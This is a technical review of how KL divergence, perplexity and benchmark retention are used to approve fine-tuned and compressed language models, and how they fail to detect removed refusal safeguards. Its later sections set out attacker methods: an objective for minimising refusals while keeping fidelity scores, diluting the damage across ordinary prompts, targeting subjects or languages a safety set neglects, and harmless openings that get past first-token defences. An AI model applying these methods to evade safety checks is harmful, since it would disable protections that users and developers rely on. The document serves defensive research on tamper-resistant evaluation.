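# Fidelity metrics that serve both defenders and attackers: KL divergence, benchmark retention and perplexity

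## Fidelity metrics and the two uses made of them

A fidelity metric scores how closely a modified language model still matches the original. Developers often modify models to teach them a task or make them cheaper to run. Testing every new version from scratch is slow and expensive, so they use fidelity metrics, which are quicker to compute. KL divergence measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original's, perplexity measures how improbable a standard text is under the model, and benchmark retention measures how much of the original's test score the modified model keeps. People who strip out a model's safety training use the same metrics to check that everything else still works.

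### What changes in a modified model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on new examples, such as medical questions or a company's own code. Compression shrinks the model by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization), setting some weights to zero (pruning), or replacing a large table of weights with the product of smaller ones (low-rank factorisation).

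Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is the main example of a safeguard, a trained behaviour that limits harm. It is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic, so fine-tuning or compression can accidentally damage it. Tampering is any change, deliberate or not, to the weights or internal activations that weakens a safeguard.

The problem is most serious for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a user can trivially switch off any filter shipped with such a model, alter the model itself, and pass on copies. Nobody can recall those copies. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an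 open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but within months it became far more accessible and popular, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

### KL divergence

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and only three continuations are possible. The original model, P, gives "mat" a probability of 0.7, "sofa" 0.2 and "roof" 0.1. A compressed copy, Q, gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The KL divergence from P to Q is

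KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) · ln( P(w) / Q(w) ), summed over every word w.

For the cat this is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1), or 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Identical distributions score zero and there is no upper limit, so a value is hard to interpret on its own.

KL divergence depends on the order of P and Q, so a KL figure is incomplete without its direction. Suppose the reply to a harmful request opens with either "Sorry" or "Sure". The original model, P, gives these probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and a tampered copy, Q, gives them 0.10 and 0.90. Forward KL, KL(P ‖ Q), averages over what the original would write and is 2.22 nats. Reverse KL, KL(Q ‖ P), averages over what the copy would write and is 3.82 nats. It is higher because the copy usually opens with "Sure", which the original almost never does. Work on compression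 mostly reports forward KL. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) uses it because the paper studies how far compression disturbs the original model's own decisions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common kind of fine-tuning that uses people's ratings as the training signal, usually penalises reverse KL.

A reported KL divergence is incomplete without its unit of text, such as a token or a whole reply. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines the divergence over whole strings, meaning every reply a model could give. Because there are infinitely many possible replies, researchers sample some and average over a set of prompts. The simplest such estimate is noisy enough to be negative at times, though the true value never is. The probability of a text is the product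 of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithms add, and *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives that the KL of a whole text equals the expected sum of its per-token KLs. A per-token figure of only 0.01 nats therefore adds up to 2 nats over a 200-token reply.

Per-token averaging can also hide a large change. If the tampered copy above and the original differ only in their predictions for the first word of a 50-token refusal, the 2.22 nats at that word average out to 0.044 per token. Compression studies usually feed both models the same fixed text and compare only their next-token predictions. If that text is the original's refusal, the score leaves out whatever the copy would have written after "Sure".

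### Perplexity and benchmark retention

Perplexity needs only one model and a text. For a text of T tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ ln q(token) ),

where q(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the text reads "The cat sat on the mat", the last word alone has a perplexity of 1/0.7 = 1.43 under the original and 1/0.6 = 1.67 under the copy, a ratio of 1.17. If the text says "sofa", the original scores 5 and the copy 3.33, and the copy looks like the better model. Over many texts that the original itself had written, the logarithm of the ratio would average out to the forward KL, 0.027 nats, which is a ratio of about 1.03. Texts written by people follow other proportions, and there the two metrics part ways.

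*Fidelity Is Not Safety* (Kennedy and Kennedy, 2026) describes how teams typically approve a compressed model. They check that its perplexity is within about 1.15 times the original's and that its accuracy on a test such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) is within the margin of error. They also compare the two networks' internal signals on random inputs.

Benchmark retention is the plainest of the three metrics:

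retention = score of the modified model / score of the original.

A model that answers 76 questions correctly where the original answered 80 retains 95%. Retention is a coarse measure because it can miss changes in a model's probabilities. If the cat sentence were a test question marked on the most probable word, both models would answer "mat" and get the same score. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) set the threshold at 99% because an unmodified model's scores vary by about 1% between runs when it picks its words at random. They cut Llama-3.3-70B from 16 bits per weight to 3.59 and kept 99.1%. A different 4-bit version of the same model kept 99.9% of its benchmark score, but could agree with the original on the next token at most about 95% of the time. They require 99% agreement before calling two output distributions practically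 indistinguishable.

An unchanged score can also conceal changed answers. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write the score as

new score = old score + V · (2f − 1) / N,

where N is the number of test prompts, V the number on which exactly one of the two models is right, and f the share of those that are improvements. With N = 100, V = 10 and f = 0.5 the score does not move at all, though ten answers changed. KL turns out to track V and to say little about f. Felicio reports a stark case: two pruned copies of one small model, with the same KL of 0.10 nats on grade-school maths problems and nearly the same number of changed token choices, of which one lost 33 points of accuracy and the other gained almost 5. For a safeguard this matters a good deal, since ten replies that all go from refusal to compliance are a different event from five going each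 way.

Studies differ on how well KL predicts retention. Helcig and colleagues find that for compressed models close to the original, retention falls roughly linearly as KL rises. Nikolić and colleagues find a strong rank correlation (−0.72) between KL and benchmark score across 28 compressed versions of a Qwen model, but no correlation among the 17 closest to the original. These findings can both be true, because when KL is very small, the loss predicted by the linear relationship is smaller than the noise in the benchmark. KL can therefore separate damaged versions from sound ones but cannot rank the sound ones.

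### The reference set

All of these numbers depend on the reference set, the prompts or texts used to compute them. A common choice is WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Shifter Quantization* (2026) follows the standard procedure of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. It evaluates 147,900 next-token predictions across 580 passages and reports each compressed model's KL, its perplexity, and the share of positions where the compressed and original models give the same token the highest probability.

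Fidelity scores depend on the text used to measure them, sometimes enough to reverse a ranking. Felicio compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models on five reference sets. On maths problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for almost all the divergence, while on encyclopedia prose the divergence is spread out. The same average KL therefore corresponds to different numbers of changed decisions. Among pairs of copies that clearly differed in how many decisions they changed, KL ranked the worse copy as better in 0.2% of cases when the model and text were the same, and in 10.8% when both could differ. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability (0.1 in the cat example), made the same mistake in 1.3% of cases.

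For fine-tuning, the reference set is usually prompts from the new task. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that KL from the original model on these prompts reliably predicts how much the model forgets elsewhere, which gives developers a reason to keep it low. Later tests found a less consistent relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that the correlation was often negative on one biomedical dataset, though with only six data points per comparison. Forgetting there meant lower scores on tests of maths and instruction following, neither of which measures refusal.

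### One score, two situations

Call the small share of possible prompts on which a safeguard acts the safety slice. If s is that slice's share of the scored tokens, the average KL splits in two:

D = (1 − s) · D(ordinary) + s · D(safety).

A value of D near zero can mean that nothing in the model changed or that only the safeguard changed. Suppose one scored token in a thousand is the opening word of a reply to a harmful request, and the tampered copy treats each as in the "Sorry" and "Sure" example. The overturned safeguard would then add 0.001 × 2.22 = 0.0022 nats to the average, which is less than the 0.004 nats Helcig and colleagues report for a compressed Llama-3.1-8B that meets their strictest standard of fidelity. On WikiText it would add nothing directly, because encyclopedia articles contain no requests to refuse. All of a model's behaviour shares the same weights, so only experiments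 can show whether anybody can change the safeguard and leave the rest alone.

The defender hopes the model is unchanged, while the attacker aims to change only its safeguard. Here θ₀ denotes the original weights, θ the modified weights, D_R the divergence on a reference set R, and ε the largest divergence either party will accept.

| | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| In words | Improve the model at a task while keeping it close to the original | Reduce refusals while keeping the model close to the original |
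| In symbols | maximise Task(θ) subject to D_R(θ₀, θ) ≤ ε | minimise Refusals(θ) subject to D_R(θ₀, θ) ≤ ε |
| Reason for the constraint | The new skill should not cost old skills or safeguards | A model that complies but has lost its skills is of little use |

Both problems exist in practice. As Amini and colleagues describe, reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a KL term to keep the model near its starting point, partly to stop it from sacrificing fluency for high ratings. This is the defender's problem with the limit replaced by a penalty: maximise Task(θ) − β · D, where β sets how heavily drift is penalised.

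*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how well open-weight models withstand tampering, studies the attacker's problem with benchmark retention in place of KL. For each model and type of attack, the researchers look for the version that gives the most harmful answers while losing no more than 10% of the original's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They impose this capability floor because, without it, the search turns up models that look dangerous on a compliance score but are too damaged to give practical help.

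The constraint is the same for defenders and attackers. A reviewer who computes D_R learns that the model is within ε of the original on R, but not what the change was meant to achieve. A small KL divergence limits how much behaviour can change on the prompts in R. If R contains no harmful requests, the limit doesn't apply to them, and an attacker can reduce refusals as far as the shared weights allow.

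### Goodhart's law and its adversarial form

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once somebody relies on it "for control purposes". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as optimisation breaking the statistical link between a goal and its proxy. Here the fidelity score is a proxy for the goal of a model that is still capable and still safe. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms that produce the effect.

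Regressional Goodhart can occur whenever people select on an imperfect proxy, because selecting the best scores also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Choosing the version with the lowest KL divergence from hundreds of compressed versions of one model is similar.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people established the correlation. This is a real concern for KL. Felicio found that standard compression methods disturb close decisions about as much as random noise of the same size would, and warns that fine-tuning needs a separate check. The finding may not hold for an edit aimed at refusals, which is not at all like random noise.

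Causal Goodhart comes from the overseer's own intervention, for example when a developer tunes a compressed model on the text that will later be used to score it.

Adversarial Goodhart requires somebody else with a different goal, who knows which metric the overseer will use. Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of it:

M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A · X.

The overseer wants G_R but can only select on M_R, which also contains an irrelevant part, X. The agent wants G_A. After seeing the overseer's choice, it selects on its own metric, M_A, which is high when G_A and X are both high. Across all cases, M_A may have no correlation with G_A. But X tends to be high among the cases that pass the overseer's threshold, and there the correlation becomes positive, so the overseer's filter helps the agent. For a fidelity metric, G_R could be an intact safeguard, X agreement with the original model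 on ordinary prompts, and G_A compliance with harmful requests.

An attacker who wants a capable model without refusals will keep its fidelity score good for their own purposes, even with no reviewer in mind. The resulting model will pass a fidelity check just as a deliberate forgery would.

Metrics also fail when there is no attacker. Kennedy and Kennedy tested how well models compressed by mild low-rank factorisation followed written procedures. The models had passed the usual checks, but they invented steps that were not in the instructions. Kennedy and Kennedy, too, attribute this to Goodhart's law. Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards.

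Accidental damage and deliberate attacks call for different evidence. If one compressed model in fifty accidentally loses its safeguard unnoticed, testing a few hundred will show roughly that rate, and a metric that correlates well with the damage will catch most of the bad ones. An attacker searches for an exception to that correlation and needs only one, so a good correlation across past models is weak evidence of protection against attacks. Measuring fidelity on a broader collection of ordinary text helps detect accidents, but it mostly tightens a constraint that an attacker already meant to satisfy.

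## KL divergence as a safety guarantee for fine-tuning

A proved inequality connects KL divergence to harm. If KL is measured on the right prompts and is low enough, the inequality guarantees that a fine-tuned model is nearly as safe as the original, no matter who chose the training data or why. A correlation could not guarantee this, because someone who searches for an exception to a correlation will often find one.

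*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) proves a guarantee of this kind for fine-tuning services, where customers upload examples and the provider trains a customised model on them. Some examples may be harmful, by accident or by design, and the provider wants to limit how much harmful behaviour the model can learn from them.

### From KL to harm in three steps

Let Harm(π) be the chance that model π gives a harmful reply to a prompt picked at random from a collection D. The original model is π₀ and the fine-tuned one is π.

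For a single prompt, the two models' probabilities of giving a harmful reply can differ by at most the total variation (TV) between the models. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of replies, and the harmful replies are one such set.

Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit on total variation in terms of KL:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2).

*ThinkSafe* (2026) gives a short proof that the KL divergence between two models is at least twice the square of their total variation distance. The proof splits all possible replies into those that the first model makes at least as likely as the second does, and the rest. If the first group has probability a under the first model and b under the second, then a − b is the total variation. Treating each group as a single outcome cannot raise the KL, since it ignores any differences within the groups. The KL between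 the resulting two-outcome distributions is always at least 2(a − b)², so the full KL is too.

The last step averages over the prompts in D. By Jensen's inequality, an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. (For two prompts with KLs of 0 and 2 nats, the average of √(KL/2) is 0.5, while the square root of the averaged value is 0.71.) Writing ε for the mean KL over D, the result is

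Harm(π) ≤ Harm(π₀) + √(ε / 2).

To guarantee that harm rises by at most 5 percentage points, the provider needs a mean KL of 0.005 nats or less. For a limit of 1 point, it needs 0.0002 nats or less.

The theorem in *Shape it Up!* has √(2ε) instead, which is twice as large. The researchers chose it for tidiness and note that the smaller value is also valid. They also add to the bound the miss rate of a guardrail model, a classifier that judges whether text is safe. The proof doesn't need this term, since the inequality above already covers all harmful replies. *NeuronGuard* (2026) applies Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities to unsafe prompts and also gets √(2ε). Its bound isn't loosened, because it limits the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation.

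The bound is attractive because it needs no definition of harm. It holds for every group of replies at once, including kinds of bad reply that nobody thought to test for, whereas a safety benchmark covers only what its judge can recognise. It also holds for any change to the weights, so an attacker can't train around it as they might train around a classifier.

The guarantee requires a KL divergence over whole replies, not a per-token average. *Shape it Up!* uses reverse KL, which averages over replies generated by the fine-tuned model, but forward KL would also work because total variation is symmetric. The divergence must also be measured on the prompts where harm matters, because a bound for one set of prompts doesn't carry over to another. *ThinkSafe* states that its own analysis does not establish such a transfer.

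### What the training method achieved

The method in *Shape it Up!* uses the guardrail model during training. Every five tokens, the guardrail reads the training reply so far and gives it a safety score V between 0 and 1. The loss on the latest five tokens is then

V · (imitation loss) + (1 − V) · λ · KL,

where λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The model learns to imitate the passages that look safe, and stays near the original on those that look harmful.

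The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a dataset of only harmful examples. Before training, the model gave safe replies to 90.2% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test. Ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 3.3%, while the new method kept it at 89.4%. Simply discarding the examples that the guardrail flagged gave 79.2%. The MMLU score stayed between 47.2% and 47.5% throughout, so ordinary fine-tuning removed nearly all of the model's safeguard but left benchmark retention at 99%.

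These results support the method but provide little evidence about the bound. The researchers never report a KL value, so nobody can compare the bound with the harm they measured. When they varied λ in one experiment, a stronger penalty did not always help. The share of safe replies was 95.0% at λ = 0.5 and 82.1% at λ = 2.

Another problem is that training penalises KL divergence on the customer's texts, but the theorem concerns KL divergence on replies that the new model would write itself. The paper links the two with a lemma that divides the training loss by the smallest value of 1 − V. On plainly safe text, such as worked maths problems, V is close to 1, so the lemma divides by a number close to zero and gives a limit on KL too high to be useful.

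### One prompt in a thousand

Suppose a provider does measure the right KL, on a realistic sample of what users ask. How much can go wrong?

Say the original model refuses harmful requests 99% of the time and the modified one refuses 1% of the time. The smallest KL that allows this change is that of the two-way choice between refusing and complying:

0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.99) = 4.50 nats.

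An attacker reaches this minimum by changing how often the model refuses without changing the wording of its refusals or its compliant answers. If one prompt in a thousand is a harmful request and the model's behavior on the other prompts stays the same, the mean KL is 0.0045 nats.

Under the bound, harm can rise by up to √(0.0045 / 2), or 4.7 percentage points. The actual rise over all prompts is 0.1 points, which is within the bound, but the safeguard against harmful requests is gone. If the model answers a million prompts a day, a thousand of them are harmful requests, and it now complies with 990 of those instead of 10. A random sample of a few hundred prompts would probably contain no harmful requests.

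The provider could ask for a guarantee on harmful requests alone. If they are a share s of all prompts, their mean KL could be as high as ε / s, and the bound for them becomes √(ε / 2s). With s = 0.001, keeping the rise to 5 points requires a mean KL over all prompts of at most 0.000005 nats per reply. Helcig and colleagues' compressed Llama-3.1-8B had a KL of 0.004 nats per token.

Measuring KL divergence on harmful requests from the start removes the dilution, and the tampered model then scores 4.5 nats, which fails any sensible limit. But an average of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over 300 tokens. At 3 nats, Pinsker's bound on the rise in any probability is 122 percentage points, which is uninformative because no probability can rise by more than 100. The bound becomes uninformative at 2 nats, and the looser form in *Shape it Up!* does so at 0.5.

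Slack in Pinsker's inequality explains only part of this. Solving the two-way formula directly shows that 3 nats is enough to raise compliance from 1% to 77%. The same 3 nats could instead come from 300 small changes of wording that leave every refusal in place. So a low whole-reply KL on harmful requests is strong evidence of safety, but it may be hard to achieve in a model that has learned anything substantial.

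### Limiting how many examples get worse

The one-in-a-thousand problem comes from averaging. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) argue that a provider should instead limit the number of bad failures. This is a tail measure, based on how often a threshold is exceeded, not on the mean.

Their argument starts from a proposition about the damage Z to a randomly chosen safety example. Let μ be a limit on the mean of Z, and τ a level of damage that nobody would accept. For any fraction α with α · τ < μ, the mean of Z can stay within μ while a fraction α of the examples has damage above τ. The proof assigns slightly more than τ to that fraction and zero to the rest. With a mean limit of 0.05 nats, for instance, just under 5% of examples can each have damage above 1 nat.

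The damage they measure is not KL. Each safety example pairs a prompt with a written safe answer, and the damage Δ is the fall in the log-probability of that answer compared with the model before fine-tuning. They require that

(share of safety examples with Δ > τ) ≤ α.

The main experiments set τ to 0.1 nats and α to 5%, so at most one example in twenty may lose more than about a tenth of its safe answer's probability.

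A count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace it with a ramp, max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0), that is never lower than the count. At each step, the program computes the ordinary update for the new task and checks whether it would push the safety constraint towards its limit faster than a permitted rate, which falls as the model nears the limit. If it would, the program subtracts just enough of the constraint's gradient to bring the update back to that rate; otherwise it leaves the update unchanged. Each step takes about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning. The formal guarantee holds only for exact gradients, but the program estimates them from ten safety examples at a time.

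The choice of β matters more than it seems to. With β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the ramp simplifies to max(10Δ, 0), and the constraint becomes

mean of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005 nats.

That is an average again. It differs from the usual one because examples that improved earn no credit, and because the limit is very strict. It is far stricter than the stated 5%: of the 5,000 safety examples, the stated rule would let 250 collapse completely, while this one has room for about five. But five in 5,000 is one in a thousand. A safe answer whose probability falls from 99% to 1% has a Δ of 4.6 nats, so the earlier example would produce a mean of 0.0046 and pass. (In practice, a collapsed example would still trigger a correction whenever it turned up in a batch of ten.)

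### Experiments on half-poisoned data

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three models. They first trained each one on the 5,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of them from an ordinary task and half of them harmful requests with harmful answers. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news stories by topic (AG News) and solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). A classifier then scored the models' replies to 700 other harmful prompts. The maths results show the trade-off most clearly:

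| Model | Harmful replies before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint | Maths accuracy before | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The constraint keeps harm at its initial level, and on the two easier tasks it lowers accuracy only slightly. For Qwen-3.5-4B on film reviews, harm is 34.0% with the constraint and 54.6% without it, while accuracy is 95.7% with it and 97.3% without it. With the constraint, harm rises only from 31.1% to 34.0% as the poisoned share of the data grows from 5% to 50%.

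The comparison included seven other defences. Two, SafeLoRA and AsFT, matched the constraint's low harm for Qwen-3.5-4B on maths, but their accuracy was below 14%. SafeGrad, from *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), is the most relevant because it uses KL. It penalises mean KL from the original model on safety data, on the reasoning that the original's full set of probabilities contains more information about safety than a single refusal. In the same maths test, SafeGrad reached 54.2% accuracy, twice the constraint's, but its harm was 49.5%.

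This supports Entesari and Fazlyab's claim that average penalties let some failures through, but does not quite prove it. SafeGrad differs from their method in several ways, and none of the seven rivals is their method with only the limit on bad examples replaced by a plain average. When they varied α from 1% to 20% on film reviews, harm stayed between 30.0% and 32.0%, with no trend. The gains may come more from enforcing a strict limit at every step than from counting failures.

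The safety of the starting models is a bigger worry. A method that preserves the original model's safety can do no better than that model, and these models gave harmful replies to between 35% and 79% of the test prompts. The initial training on safe answers had raised harm in the two larger models. In an appendix, Entesari and Fazlyab started from a safer version of Qwen-3.5-4B, with a harm rate of 20.4%. Constrained fine-tuning on film reviews raised this to 37.8%, worse than the 34.0% they got when they started from the less safe version. They conclude that the probability of the written safe answers doesn't fully capture the extra safety, and that the safer model may need a smaller τ.

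### An attacker who knows the rule

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must pass. Here the attacker might know τ, α and the 5,000 safety examples, and would have several ways around the constraint.

Attackers could use prompts unlike those in the safety set, such as prompts on a subject it neglects or in another language. The KL constraint applies only to the examples in that set. The 700 test prompts come from the same collection, BeaverTails, so good results on them don't show whether the constraint also protects the model on other kinds of prompts.

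An attacker could also deliberately concentrate the tolerated damage on the dangerous subject most useful to them, whereas accidental damage would probably be spread across subjects. If fewer than 5% of the safety examples concern that subject, the model could lose every refusal on it and still pass a reviewer who enforces the stated 5% rule exactly.

The method's subtlest weakness is that it measures damage on a fixed set of written answers. A fifty-token refusal may have started with a probability of one in a billion, because there are so many ways to phrase a refusal. A model can keep that probability unchanged and still move nearly all the rest from refusals to harmful answers. KL over whole replies doesn't have this weakness, because it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible reply. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that a fixed set of answers is a limitation, and suggest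 judging the model's own replies during training.

They don't test any of these attacks. Their poisoned data are ordinary harmful questions and answers, and only the proportion varies. The approach also assumes that the provider runs the training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it without the constraint, and a reviewer can then only measure the finished weights.

### KL on harmful prompts

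When KL is used to measure finished weights, the natural fix is to compute it where the safeguard acts. Several studies have done this, with mostly encouraging results.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, studied instruction data that looks harmless but weakens refusals. They ranked examples by how strongly each would push a model towards compliance, then fine-tuned on either the 1,000 highest-ranked or the 1,000 lowest-ranked. With Llama3-8B and the Dolly dataset, training on the highest-ranked examples raised the rate of harmful replies on the HEx-PHI test from 5.9% to 91.0%, while training on the lowest-ranked reduced it to 1.4%. On the same harmful prompts, KL divergence from the original model was very small after training on low-ranked data but large after training on high-ranked data, especially in the first few tokens.

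*LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the training data so that fine-tuning would disturb the first tokens of a reply less. Averaged over two tasks, its better variant gave safe replies to 98.0% of direct harmful requests, compared with 82.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. On harmful prompts, the variant's KL was clearly lower than that of the other methods over the first four tokens and about the same over the next four. This suggests that preserving the early tokens improved safety, though the evidence comes from one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and a chart without a correlation coefficient. The variant gave only partial protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a refusal. It handled 59.6% of them safely, compared with 90.3% for the original model and 38.8% for the ordinarily fine-tuned model.

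The first tokens matter because even a model without safety training will usually keep refusing once its reply has begun with an apology. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that training therefore has little effect on later positions, so the safeguard is concentrated in the opening words. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) bases a defence on a similar idea, applying a KL penalty only to the tokens that matter for safety.

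A KL figure on harmful prompts is still interpretable only if the reader knows which model it was measured from. *SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three telecoms datasets and mostly measured KL from the base model, which had never had safety training. A high value is therefore good, because it means the safeguard is still present. In one test, the model farthest from the base gave harmful replies to 17.5% of prompts, the next to 18.2% and the closest to 27.0%. Harmful replies fell as KL rose, as expected, but the comparison covers only three models.

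Even with a safe starting model, a high KL doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the model more or less safe. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained a model to reason about safety, which made it safer. The model's KL from its starting point was high throughout its replies to safety prompts and very low on general ones. Of these studies, it comes closest to directly comparing the two kinds of prompt, and it supports the concern in the one-in-a-thousand example that a large change in safety behaviour can barely affect KL on ordinary prompts. None of the studies computes KL on both harmful and ordinary prompts across a varied set of modified models and tests which better predicts harm. The case for using harmful prompts rests on the arithmetic of dilution and on separate experiments that support the same conclusion.

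The case for measuring KL divergence only on the first tokens is weaker. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer it. The divergence between the model before and after this training peaks near the token that records the decision, well after the opening words. Checking only the first four tokens would miss most of the important divergence in that model.

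An attacker can exploit the same blind spot. *Shape it Up!* tests Deep Token, an earlier defence that applies a heavy KL penalty to the first five tokens. After fine-tuning on plain harmful data, a model with this defence still gave safe replies to 51.5% of AdvBench requests. When each harmful answer in the training data instead began with a harmless-sounding opening that ran past those five tokens, the figure fell to 1.0%. KL divergence measured over a whole 300-token reply would register the change in the model's behaviour, but it would also register every harmless change of wording.

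## Compressed models approved on quality scores

Compression shows how fidelity metrics perform when there is no attacker, because people who compress a model want it to be smaller and cheaper to run, and would prefer that nothing else change.

### How compression works and how teams check it

A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, and 4-bit quantization rounds it to one of sixteen. This cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. The simplest methods round every weight to the nearest allowed value. AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods, first run sample text through the model and use the results to choose the rounded values. GGUF files, which llama.cpp uses, come in several sizes, such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K. The number after the Q is roughly the number of bits per weight.

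Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Low-rank compression replaces a large table of weights with two thin ones that together hold fewer numbers. A 4,096 × 4,096 table holds 16.8 million numbers, while a 4,096 × 1,000 table and a 1,000 × 4,096 table together hold 8.2 million. The usual technique, singular value decomposition (SVD), breaks the original table into components ordered by strength and drops the weakest.

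*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports that much of the research on compression judges its results by perplexity on Wikipedia text and by multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU. These scores are easy to compute and don't require anyone to judge whether a reply is harmful. Compressed models also do very well on them. A GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B kept 99.9% of the original's knowledge score, but only 81% of its reasoning score and 84% of its safety score. Von Rad and colleagues suspect that this gap is an example of Goodhart's law, since developers have long used these knowledge tests to choose their methods.

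Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that third parties often make 4-bit copies of a model with a single command, and that people usually check only the copies' capability.

### Fifty-one combinations of model and format

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether a good quality score can justify skipping the safety tests. It covers 51 combinations of model and format: six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights, at up to seven GGUF precision levels each, plus five AWQ copies and six GPTQ copies. Forty-five of the 51 are compressed copies, and the other six are baselines.

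Each combination answered 735 quality prompts, including summarization tasks, coding tasks and exam questions. The main quality scores were BERTScore (closeness in meaning to a reference answer), ROUGE-L (wording shared with the reference) and a coherence score. Another 468 prompts tested safety with harmful requests from AdvBench, jailbreaks, and questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) or social stereotypes (BBQ).

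Kadadekar calls a combination a hidden-danger row if quality drops by no more than 2 percentage points while refusals drop by at least 10. Nine combinations met this definition, and a tenth came close, with quality dropping just over 2 points. Seven of the nine were among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
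| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The top rows are odd because a copy with a quarter of the bits should not score 8 points higher than its original. The rise suggests that its answers changed a great deal. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) separates capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, from distance metrics, such as KL divergence and the share of answers that switched between right and wrong. A rise in accuracy counts as an improvement, while distance metrics measure change in either direction. If the 2-point tolerance applied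 in both directions, four of the nine hidden-danger rows would fail it, including the three with the largest refusal losses. The other five would still pass, despite refusal losses of 12 to 23 points, so they are better evidence against approving models on quality scores, though their losses are less striking than 68 points.

Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across the compressed versions of each model, using 36 pairings of a quality score with a safety score. In every pairing, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. BERTScore and refusals, for example, rose and fell together in three models and moved in opposite directions in the other three. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because six coin tosses give at least one head and one tail 97% of the time, so about 35 of the 36 pairings would split even if quality and safety were unrelated. The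 result is still evidence against a strong relationship that holds for every model, which a team would need before using quality scores to judge safety.

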